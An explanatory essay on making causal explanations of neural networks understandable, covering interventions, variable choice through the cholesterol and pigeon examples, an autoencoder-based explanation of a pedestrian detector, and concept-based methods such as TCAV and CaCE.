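# Explaining a model by intervening on concepts: what makes a causal explanation understandable to humans

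## Causal explanation and the choice of variables

A causal explanation of an AI model picks out a quantity, in the input or inside the model, and describes how the output would change if that quantity changed. A loan applicant wants such an explanation to learn what to do differently next time, and a radiologist wants one to learn whether a diagnostic model reacts to the tumour or to the make of the scanner. An engineer with access to a model can read and alter every number in it, so the hard part is choosing which quantities to put in the explanation. That problem is older than AI, and much of the best thinking about it comes from debates about other examples, including cholesterol and a pigeon.

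### Networks and interventions

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long calculations made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, such as pixels or numbers that represent words, later layers work on the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the output. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Because no one chooses the weights by hand, the people who built a network generally can't tell what a given neuron is for.

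Here is an invented network, absurdly small, that scores loan applicants from their income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

- neuron A = income − debt, or 0 if that is negative
- neuron B = debt − 2, or 0 if that is negative
- score = 3 × A − B

For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, A's activation is 2 and B's is 1, so the score is 5.

An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. For example, an engineer can set neuron A to 0 without changing the applicant's income or debt, and the score falls from 5 to −1. The standard notation for this, popularized by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(A = 0). The "do" distinguishes setting A to 0 from observing that A is 0, because the two can lead to very different scores.

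A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and, usually, a noise term that stands for everything the modeller left out. In a model of smoking, yellow fingers and lung cancer, one equation makes finger colour depend on smoking, and another makes cancer depend on smoking and noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population smokes, that all smokers and no one else have yellow fingers, and that 15 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer. The cancer rate among people with yellow fingers is then 15 per cent. Painting everyone's fingers yellow is the intervention do(fingers = yellow), which replaces the equation for finger colour with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Everyone now has yellow fingers, and the cancer rate is 8 per cent, the same as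 in the whole population before the intervention. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause that makes yellow fingers and cancer go together although neither causes the other.

Experimenters usually break such links with chance. Spirtes (2009), in *A Tutorial On Causal Inference*, describes a randomised experiment as one kind of manipulation, in which the outcome of a randomising device sets the variable. But not every way of changing a variable counts as a clean test of it. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation many of these debates take as their starting point, sets three conditions for an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y, and Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates them:

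- The intervention breaks all the other arrows into X.
- It has no influence on Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

Overwriting a neuron meets the first two conditions almost by construction. An engineer could still violate the third, for instance by overwriting neuron A only for applicants with high debts and then comparing their scores with everyone else's. Things that people care about are harder to change in isolation. Someone who rewrites a letter to make it more polite will probably also make it longer, so if a model's score then changes, politeness may not be the cause.

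### Counterfactuals, mediators, total and direct effects

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case, to this person or for this input, if one variable had been different. To calculate it in a structural causal model, one uses what actually happened to work out the values of the noise terms, makes the intervention, and then recomputes everything downstream with the noise unchanged. This is hard for a smoker with lung cancer, because the data rarely show how susceptible that person was. A network without randomness has no noise to recover, so one rerun gives the exact answer. If the applicant's debt had been 1 instead of 3, neuron A would have had the activation 4 and neuron B the activation 0, and the score would have been 12. But even full access to the weights can't show whether the applicant would have had a different income if he had never borrowed, because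 that depends on his life outside the network.

A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. In Dong's example, a person's sex influences their choice of college major, and this influence may partly run through sex bias in the surrounding society. The total effect of sex is the change in the choice of major that an ideal intervention on sex produces through all routes. The direct effect is the change that remains when interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed, including sex bias. Dong suspects that nobody can identify this direct effect from the available observations, because they all come from societies where the bias is constantly present.

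Raising the debt in the loan network from 3 to 4 lowers the score from 5 to 1, a total effect of −4. If neuron A is held at 2, the same change lowers the score only to 4, so debt has a direct effect of −1 in a causal model that includes neuron A but not neuron B. If neuron B is also held fixed, the score doesn't change. Whether debt affects the score directly therefore depends on which neurons the modeller includes as variables.

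### What it takes to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the commonsense idea that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. Woodward (1997), *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds a theory of explanation on this idea. In this theory, explaining something means showing what would have been different under intervention. This requires tracing patterns of counterfactual dependence, and the generalisations that describe these patterns have to remain stable under certain kinds of change.

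The minimum requirements for a causal explanation in Blanchard's *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020) are low. The explanation must include a true statement that some variable X had the value x, and a causal claim of the form Y = f(X) that correctly gives Y's values under interventions on X. At least one other value of X must yield a different Y. "The score was 5 because the debt was 3" meets these requirements, since a debt of 1 would have produced a score of 12. Beyond that minimum, explanations differ in how many what-if questions they let a reader answer. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) also uses this measure, giving one generalisation more explanatory power than another if it can be used to answer a wider range of such questions.

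By that standard, it is hard to see how anything could beat the network itself, yet the network is useless to a person as an explanation. Treating every neuron as a variable and every weighted sum as an equation produces a structural causal model with no noise and no overlooked confounders, which gives the right output under every intervention on every neuron. But even a fairly small language model has seven billion weights, and reading one per second without stopping would take about 220 years. Reading them all would not help much with the radiologist's question about the make of the scanner, because no variable has that name. The effect of the scanner, if there is one, runs through thousands of activations, none of which a person would recognize as meaning "scanner".

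*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) distinguishes an explanation that exists in principle, because the facts follow from some theory, from one that someone has stated in a form that shows readers the pattern of dependence. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet said in the 1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred. Neural networks are a stranger case because engineers can run the fundamental theory. They can use the network to answer any what-if question about its neurons within seconds. But they get only one answer at a time, and a collection of single answers is not yet a pattern that people can grasp.

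An explanation of a model has to meet two standards, and it can meet one without the other. It is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, including under intervention. It is understandable if its intended reader can grasp it and use it to predict or act. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, writing about language-processing systems in 2020, argued for a similar separation between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. People can be convinced without understanding, and a smooth false story often convinces them more than a true one. In his 2019 survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, Tim Miller reports that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another* and expect a few selected causes in reply. The complete neuron-level model is perfectly faithful but doesn't answer that kind of question or select a few causes,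 while "The applicant seemed unreliable" is easy to understand but may be entirely false.

The usual way to make a causal explanation understandable is to restate it in fewer and more familiar terms. An explanatory variable is any quantity that an explanation presents as making a difference to the output. A concept is an explanatory variable that is meant to carry a meaning for people, such as "years of experience", and a vocabulary is the full set of concepts in which an explanation may be stated. Researchers working on a pedestrian detector acknowledged in 2018 that the restated explanation may end up as obscure as the model. Restating can also go wrong in a less obvious way, even when everyone knows exactly what the words mean.

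### The cholesterol problem

Doctors measure total cholesterol, and patients remember their number. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to show that even a familiar variable can lack a definite effect.

Total cholesterol is a sum. One part, LDL, promotes heart disease in their example, and another part, HDL, protects against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's risk of heart disease in per cent is

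risk = 10 + 0.10 × LDL − 0.15 × HDL

A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 170 and a risk of 14.5 per cent. Raising the total by 20 increases the risk by 2 percentage points if the whole rise is LDL, lowers it by 3 if the whole rise is HDL, and leaves it unchanged if 12 of the rise is LDL and 8 is HDL. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 is therefore undefined until someone specifies how the rise comes about, and neither better data nor a bigger trial would change that.

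The original version, in Spirtes and Scheines, *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), uses probabilities. HDL and LDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if the total is set to medium with high LDL, and 0.1 if it is set to medium with high HDL. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so the instruction "bring total cholesterol to medium" can greatly raise or lower the risk. Among people who already have a medium level, the rate is about 0.61, which describes that group correctly but doesn't predict the result of either intervention.

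According to Spirtes and Scheines, an analyst asked for the effect could honestly report the whole range, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or admit to not being able to tell. Reporting a single number would be misleading, but a randomised trial would produce just that. The number would depend on the mixture of LDL and HDL that the trial's diet or drug happened to bring about, and nothing in the results would reveal this. Casini, Moneta and Capasso found in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that ill-defined variables can also mislead the standard methods for discovering causal structure from data.

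Whether setting a variable has a definite effect depends on the outcome being explained. Spirtes and Scheines add a variant in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, however the total is made up. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 at a low level, 0.3 at a medium level and 0.8 at a high one. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. A concept therefore has to be checked separately for each outcome. "Years of experience" might have a definite effect on one output of a hiring model and none on another.

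Researchers disagree about how strict to be about this. Some have argued that obesity should not be treated as a cause, because diet, exercise and surgery can produce the same body mass index with different consequences for health. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which is properly a vector of many factors. The effect of that vector can be well defined even if nobody can measure all of it. Dong finds this too relaxed for contested categories such as race, where people disagree about what an intervention would change, but agrees that inconsistent results are only a symptom of an underlying problem. Two studies of the "same" variable may clash because the variable combines parts with different effects, as total cholesterol does, or because one of the interventions also changed something else. The first problem requires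 a different variable, and the second requires a cleaner intervention or a correction. Anyone who edits a concept in two ways and gets two different responses from a model has to work out which of these problems is responsible.

Dong also warns that finer variables are not always better. Coarse variables are easier to measure, simplify the model, and bring out patterns across a broad range of cases. These advantages can justify some looseness in the effect.

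### Criteria for good variables

Woodward's theory of causation asks almost nothing of a variable except that it have at least two possible values. His criteria for choosing *good* variables come on top of that, and they hold other things being equal, so they can pull against each other:

- An intervention on the variable should have an unambiguous effect on the outcome of interest. Total cholesterol fails here.
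- Any value of one variable should be logically compatible with any value of another. This keeps LDL, HDL and their total from standing side by side as three separate causes. With LDL held fixed, as Dong points out for sums of this kind, an intervention on the total simply is an intervention on the other part.
- The relationship should be stable, meaning that it continues to hold when background conditions change.
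- The variable should be proportional to the effect: it should capture the conditions under which the effect varies, at the right grain.
- The resulting causal model should be sparse, with few arrows, and the causes in it should have reasonably specific effects.
- Where possible, people should be able to measure the variable and manipulate it.

Several of these concern how variables fit together, so a variable can be bad in one company and acceptable in another. The invented risk equation shows this. Replace LDL and HDL by two other quantities, their total T and their difference D = LDL − HDL. The same equation becomes

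risk = 10 − 0.025 × T + 0.125 × D

In this version, total cholesterol does have a definite effect. Raising it by 20 *with the difference held fixed* means adding 10 to both LDL and HDL, and the risk falls by half a point. The two equations predict the same risk for every patient. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) discusses Spirtes's general result that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equivalently, which suggests that there is no single "correct" set. It then explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can narrow the choice. In the cholesterol case, most people would choose LDL and HDL because a drug can act on one of them and because hardly anyone has wondered about the difference between the two. These are decent reasons, but they have as much to do with the people who want the explanation as with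 the disease.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

Philosophers have used an example from Stephen Yablo to debate why one might prefer a coarse explanation to a detailed one. A pigeon trained to peck at red objects and no others sees a scarlet card and pecks. Most people think that "because the card was red" explains the peck better than "because the card was scarlet". Woodward agreed on grounds of proportionality, because citing scarlet wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson card.

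Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the theory cannot deliver this verdict because the verdict depends on the variable's other value, which the theory leaves open. The variable could have just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore satisfies proportionality, as Woodward first defined it, just as well as "red rather than not red" does.

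The natural repair is to require that the variable cover all the ways the effect might come about or fail to. This rule favors red over scarlet-or-cyan, which leaves out purple, but it also favors explanations of a kind no scientist gives. The pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin, or stimulated its cerebellum with a current. A variable whose value is "red card or food or tickling or stimulation" covers more ground than red does, so by the same rule it should explain the peck better. Ecologists who blamed a shortage of rabbits on foxes would likewise have to cite foxes-or-flood-or-hunters-or-influenza.

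Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability would not bring the explanation back to a more specific variable such as red. The catch-all variable does need more background conditions than red, since each of its routes to a peck has its own, but those conditions can be built into the variable. It then takes one value in every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck and the other value in the rest. This variable is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics, yet the explanation it yields amounts to "the pigeon pecked because circumstances were of the pecking sort". She concludes that variables need some further limit. To her, restricting them to metaphysically natural properties seems hardly better than copying whatever scientists already do, and restricting them to what people can presently manipulate seems too dependent on current tools.

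She makes another point in passing that matters more for neural networks. When the alternative to a coarse explanation is a full account of the mechanism, with all the parts and the causal links between them, she says the full account is uncontroversially better by interventionist standards. It answers every what-if question that the coarse one does, and others besides. For a network, the neuron-by-neuron account would then be the better explanation.

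Blanchard's reply to the catch-all variable depends on what counts as an intervention. Changing only the card, from red to green, would have prevented the peck. The "red" explanation contains that information. The catch-all explanation doesn't, because an intervention on the catch-all variable has to control the feeding and the tickling as well as the card. A reader given only the catch-all explanation can't tell whether the pigeon pecked because somebody tickled it, in which case changing the card would have done nothing. Replacing "scarlet" with "red" loses no information about which interventions would have mattered, but replacing "red" with the catch-all does. This is because a card can be only one of scarlet, crimson and cyan at a time, whereas a red card and a tickle can occur together. On this view, covering more cases improves an explanation when those cases are mutually exclusive.

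Woodward concedes that the old definition of proportionality was inadequate and replaces it with a preference, among true causal claims about an effect, for those that more fully represent the pattern of dependence. Scarlet-or-cyan does poorly by this standard because it leaves out every other colour. The catch-all does worse than a model in which card, food and tickling are separate variables, since only that model can represent what happens when someone blindfolds the pigeon and then tickles it. Woodward accepts that the new definition allows the coarse description "red" but doesn't require it, because a variable that distinguishes every shade on the spectrum, together with a rule for which shades produce pecking, represents the pattern just as fully.

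We can explain the pigeon's pecking by the card being red because, once the card is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Total cholesterol lacks it in the invented equation, where the split between LDL and HDL still matters a great deal for a given total. Experimenters can test whether a concept used to explain a network is like red or like total cholesterol by varying the network's activations while the concept keeps its value and watching the output. Causal abstraction, a formal relation between detailed and simpler causal models, makes this requirement precise.

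These replies deal well with the gerrymandered variables but less well with the mechanism argument. Franklin-Hall was looking for a reason to prefer high-level explanations that would hold even if people had unlimited time and memory. Woodward permits such explanations but does not supply that reason. This matters little to someone explaining a model to a loan applicant, because the applicant's limits are the whole reason for leaving out the neurons. But then the preference for familiar concepts comes from the reader, and the network's variables may not match those concepts. A variable can screen off all the detail beneath it even if no human language has a word for it.

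## A pedestrian detector explained by automatically extracted features

One way to find variables that suit a network is to use a second network to find them. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, tried this on networks that detect pedestrians and recognise birds. All three worked at the company Charles River Analytics, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through its explainable AI programme. The researchers require variables that people can understand, because otherwise the explanation may be as obscure as the model.

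### Two conditions on the concepts

Harradon and colleagues accept that a network's neurons already make up a correct causal model, but they object that this model limits the questions people can ask. For example, a user can't ask whether a pedestrian's head mattered, because she can switch off only neurons.

They therefore want to replace the neurons R with a set of concepts C, which some function computes from the neurons' activations. With I for the input and O for the output, the function should ideally satisfy two conditions:

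∫ P(O, I, R) dR = ∫ P(O, I, C) dC

P(O, I | R, do(i)) = P(O, I | C, do(i))

The first equation requires both models to give the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs after summing over everything in between. The second requires both to respond the same way when someone changes the input, for instance by removing the head from a photograph.

These conditions exclude very little. Neither involves an intervention on a concept, so a model could meet both and still be wrong about what happens when a concept changes. A model whose only concept is the network's own output score also meets both, and its explanation is that the network detected a pedestrian because its pedestrian score was high. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), whose method Harradon and colleagues build on, had already noticed this degenerate solution in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, where they call it perfectly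 faithful but not interpretable.

### The inverse-matrix argument

The pedestrian study also describes inserting two layers into a network. The first multiplies the activations by a matrix, and the second multiplies the result by the inverse of that matrix, which undoes the change exactly. The activations between the two layers can be any reversible mixture of the original ones, and the output stays the same for every input.

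The invented loan network from the previous section has two neurons, A and B, and its score is 3 × A − B. An engineer could insert two units after them:

- S = A + B
- D = A − B

The next layer recovers A as half of S + D, and B as half of S − D. For the applicant with A = 2 and B = 1, S is 3 and D is 1, so the new formula, S + 2 × D, still gives a score of 5. Intervening on S while holding D fixed gives a definite answer, as with the total and the difference of LDL and HDL. Explanations in terms of A and B and in terms of S and D can both be correct, so causal correctness doesn't determine which variables to use. Harradon and colleagues conclude that a network's existing activations need not be special, and that one should look for the most interpretable transformation of them.

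*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already measured how much this choice matters to people. The researchers took a 256-unit layer from AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places, and compared each unit with 1,197 visual concepts that people had marked in pictures. A unit counted as a lamp detector, for example, if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the lamps. The researchers then applied a random rotation, which mixes the units reversibly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer carries exactly the same information. In a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they also retrained the upper layers, and accuracy reached 51.7 per cent on the rotated units and 51.9 per cent on the original ones.

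So two versions of a layer can work equally well in the network but differ greatly in how readable they are. But the original units were much more readable than a random mixture of them, which suggests that a network's own activations are a less arbitrary starting point than the inverse-matrix argument implies. This may be because the simple function each neuron applies to its sum acts on neurons one at a time, and so treats them differently from mixtures. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this reading. In two networks with no such function at the point of measurement, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units, although those networks had far fewer units that matched a concept even before rotation.

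### Extracting the features

Harradon and colleagues want a small set of concepts that together keep all the information the network needs for its task. For images, they also want each concept to be active in contiguous areas with consistent visual features.

The networks in the study apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so each detector's activations form a map of where its pattern occurs. To condense the many maps in a layer, the researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The code is itself a stack of maps, which they call feature images. They insert the trained autoencoder into the original network so that all of the layer's output must pass through the code.

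Training reduces a weighted sum of three penalties, or losses:

- The *shallow* loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the original activations and the reconstructed ones.
- The *deep* loss compares outputs. The rest of the network runs once on the original activations and once on the reconstructed ones, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
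- The *interpretability* loss has a sparsity term, which pushes most of the code towards zero, and a total-variation term, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points of a map. A cross-entropy term joins them, and the three together should make the features smooth and independent.

The deep loss gets a much larger weight than the shallow one, so the autoencoder may distort the activations somewhat as long as the network still gives the same output. This freedom helps it find a more readable code, but the altered network may then compute its output differently. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, where they trained sparse autoencoders, later relatives of this method, with the same kind of output loss. The outputs matched well, but the activations in later layers drifted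 far from the original ones. Adding a penalty on the later layers largely fixed this. Harradon and colleagues have only the lightly weighted shallow loss to prevent such drift, and they report no figures on how closely the activations or the outputs matched.

Qi and colleagues attached a single module near the output. The pedestrian study uses autoencoders at several depths so that an explanation can run from simple features to complex ones. The researchers train the shallowest autoencoder first and insert it into the network before training the next. They mention three or four autoencoders per network, though their results for the main pedestrian network list features from five levels.

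The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight to give interpretability against accuracy, so Harradon and colleagues looked at the resulting images and changed the weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable", which took one or two rounds per dataset. The inverse-matrix argument showed that something other than causal correctness must select the variables, and here the researchers did part of that selecting by eye.

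### Switching features off

Harradon and colleagues don't intervene on the original activations because activations in a layer depend on one another in complicated ways. Changing a few of them could produce a combination that no picture would cause, and the network's response to it might be misleading. They expect the autoencoder to have learned these dependencies, so that changing the code produces realistic activations. As a precaution, they intervene only by setting a whole feature image to zero.

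Zero is at least a common value for a sparse feature, but a code in which the feature for a person's outline is zero while those for the head and feet remain active may not correspond to any photograph. The researchers did not test whether the decoded activations were realistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that activate hidden pathways. A check for realism might still have missed the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers planted such pathways in networks, and on one task the usual distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had used them.

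To collect data, Harradon and colleagues ran training images through the spliced network and zeroed each feature image independently with probability 0.1. With 30 feature images, that would zero three per run on average. Because the zeroing is random, a zeroed feature no longer depends on its usual causes, as in a randomised experiment. They then discarded features that hardly varied, averaged each remaining image into one number and sorted the numbers into two bins, roughly "low" and "high". Using more bins did not make the data more probable under their model.

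That model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The researchers drew the arrows in advance, from every feature at one level to every feature at the next, and estimated only the probabilities from the data. The top of the diagram contains the picture's class label, such as "pedestrian", and any other labels that come with the picture, but not the picture itself. The model therefore has no variables for pixels and can't represent removing a head from a photograph, which is the kind of intervention the second condition concerns. Harradon and colleagues do not test whether the model meets either condition.

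The averaging brings back the cholesterol problem, because a map can have a high mean when one person fills the frame or when weak activity covers the whole pavement. If the detector responds differently to these two cases, setting the feature to "high" has no definite effect. The experiments only switched features off, so any estimate of the effect of setting a feature to "high" comes from pictures in which it was already high.

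### The expected causal effect

To rank the features, the study defines the effect of setting a feature to the value x on an outcome y:

Effect(x → y, Z) = P(y | do(x), Z′) − P(y | Z′)

Here Z is whatever one has observed about the case, and Z′ is the part of Z that does not lie downstream of the feature. The formula compares an intervention with leaving the feature alone. The *expected causal effect* is the average of this over the feature's possible values, weighted by how probable each value is given all the evidence:

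Expected effect = Σ P(x | Z) × Effect(x → y, Z)

Suppose, with invented numbers and no confounders, that a feature is high in half of all pictures, and that the detector reports a pedestrian in 90 per cent of the pictures where the feature is high and 50 per cent of those where it is low. The overall rate is 70 per cent, so setting the feature to high raises the probability of a detection by 0.2, and setting it to low reduces it by 0.2. Without evidence about a particular picture, the two effects have equal weight and the expected effect is zero, even though moving the feature from low to high raises the probability by 0.4. If we know that the detector reported a pedestrian, the probability that the feature was high is about 0.64, and the expected effect is about 0.06.

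An expected causal effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the evidence behind it. Harradon and colleagues do not state which evidence they used for their published averages. A value of 0.1 does not mean that detections become 10 percentage points less likely when the feature disappears.

### What the pedestrian detector responded to

The researchers applied the method to three combinations of network and data, but published expected effects only for VGG16, a widely used image network, on the Inria dataset of pedestrian photographs. They list 14 features. The table below shows the strongest feature at each level and the weakest overall. Level 0 is the shallowest.

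| Feature | Expected causal effect | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, feature 6 | 0.175 | none |
| Level 3, feature 3 | 0.097 | a person's outline |
| Level 2, feature 10 | 0.057 | none |
| Level 1, feature 3 | 0.028 | none |
| Level 0, feature 27 | 0.017 | none |
| Level 3, feature 28 | 0.0007 | feet |

People can also use the model to answer questions about single pictures. In one photograph, the outline feature had the largest effect, 0.13, so someone debugging the detector could start with that feature.

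The strongest feature has no name, and the paper shows no set of similar pictures from which a reader could guess one. This is a serious gap in an explanation meant for people, because they know least about the variable that matters most. That feature may also be the least informative. The strongest effect at each level grows steadily with depth, as we would expect if a feature's effect depended more on its closeness to the output than on its content. A feature at the deepest level could be little more than the output "pedestrian" in another form, much like the degenerate solution that Qi and colleagues warned about.

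The outline and the feet are on the same level, so depth can't explain the more than hundredfold difference between them. Harradon and colleagues suggest that whether feet are visible may have little effect on the detector. That would be useful to know, since parked cars often hide people's feet, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers switched off only one feature, and others may respond to feet as well. Feet also take up little of a picture, so averaging a map over the whole frame could hide most of what the feature does. A direct test would be to remove the feet from photographs and run the detector again.

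The researchers named the features last. For each feature, they chose a picture, searched the dataset for others with the most similar map, and looked for what the pictures had in common. They settled on "outline" and "feet" for the pedestrian detector, and "head" and "body colour" for the bird network. Another viewer might have called the outline feature "upright shape", which would lead to a different prediction about lamp posts. The researchers did not check the names against the rest of the data, which can matter. In the longer *Network Dissection* paper, for example, a random mixture of units looked like a very consistent head detector in its top pictures but matched heads less well over the whole dataset.

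### Are smooth and sparse features understandable?

The interpretability loss rewards maps that are mostly blank, with a few smooth patches. This is sensible because a viewer can point to a patch and ask what is in it, which is hard to do with specks scattered across a picture. Qi and colleagues wanted localised concepts for the same reason, and they note that people like short explanations, such as calling something a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak.

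But the loss measures only the shape of a map, so it wouldn't penalize a smooth patch that always covered an elbow and part of a railing. Some familiar concepts also aren't compact. Harradon and colleagues hope that future versions will reveal when a classifier fails because it is dark outside, but darkness fills the entire picture, and a sparsity penalty discourages a feature that is active everywhere.

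The best test of the idea that compact maps are easier to understand went against it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied 767 units from nine image networks. They showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it very little, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. If the idea were right, people should have done better on units whose maps had high local contrast. Within each network, the correlation between local contrast and people's scores was between −0.24 and 0.14. Sparseness did not reliably predict the scores either. Nobody had trained these units to be smooth or sparse, so a strong penalty might still help, but the pedestrian study offers no evidence that it does.

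Zimmermann and colleagues also give a reason to distrust names based on a few striking examples. People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the new pictures were the most extreme available, but their scores dropped sharply when the pictures were only slightly less extreme. They had therefore understood much less of the unit's overall behaviour than the 80 per cent score suggested.

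There is better evidence for a different kind of sparsity, using few features per decision. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), people correctly guessed a model's predictions in about 63 per cent of cases when its final layer used few features. This supports keeping the list of concepts short, but it provides little evidence about whether each concept should look like a tidy patch.

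The alternative is to start with concepts that people already have, as Bau and colleagues did with their labelled pictures. Their method can't match a unit to a concept that has no label, even one that is obvious to a viewer. Qi and colleagues avoided human concepts so that their method would also work in fields where people have no expertise. That is a good reason to extract features automatically in general, but a weak one for pedestrians, because everyone can name the parts of a body.

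Harradon and colleagues did not run a user study. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), who included members of the same group, gave 22 people causal explanations of a pedestrian classifier. The participants' trust and acceptance went up, but they did not get better at predicting the system. The group also switched to concepts defined by users. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, its system looks for these concepts inside a network, then systematically includes or removes them to measure their effect.

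## A face classifier explained by age, hair and glasses

Researchers can start with words that people already use, such as "grey hair", and then look for a way to change only that attribute. When a second network extracts the features instead, people have to work out afterwards what each one means. Faces suit the first approach because the CelebA dataset contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including whether the person is young, wears glasses or has grey hair.

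### Sensitivity to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a user runs a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network. A simple classifier then learns a flat boundary between the activations that the two sets produce in one layer. The direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped pictures, represents "striped".

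Let v be a vector of length 1 in this direction, f(x) the layer's activations for a picture x, and h the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the rate at which it rises as the activations move in the direction v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. The size of S(x) doesn't affect the score, so a strong influence counts the same as a barely measurable one.

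Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues relearn each concept's direction many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. A major advantage of the method is that anyone can add a concept without retraining the network. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested.

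The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people were shown heat maps of the pixels that mattered and asked whether the image or the caption was more important to the network. They answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The study did not test how well people did with TCAV scores.

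### Concepts that occur together

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) showed that TCAV can give a high score to a concept that a network does not use. The researchers trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned not to use colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the highest possible, probably because colour and orientation were correlated in the data.

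The researchers proposed measuring the causal concept effect instead:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, and E is the average. The effect also depends on how the images are produced. For example, one can set "car" to 1 by pasting a car into a street scene or by photographing a street with a parked car.

Real photographs don't come with changed versions, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures from random numbers and, in this case, labels for the class and the concept. It generates pairs of pictures from the same random numbers but with different concept labels. The estimated effect of the concept is the average difference between the classifier's outputs for the two pictures in each pair. The table compares this estimate with the true effect, TCAV, and a plain comparison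 of pictures with and without the concept.

| Task and concept | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Generator's estimate | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar direction, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bar direction, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
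| Woman or man (CelebA), blonde hair | 60% / 40% | about 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Woman or man (CelebA), blonde hair | 99% / 1% | about 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

On a fourth dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, the generator's estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, while the plain comparison's estimates were 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effects.
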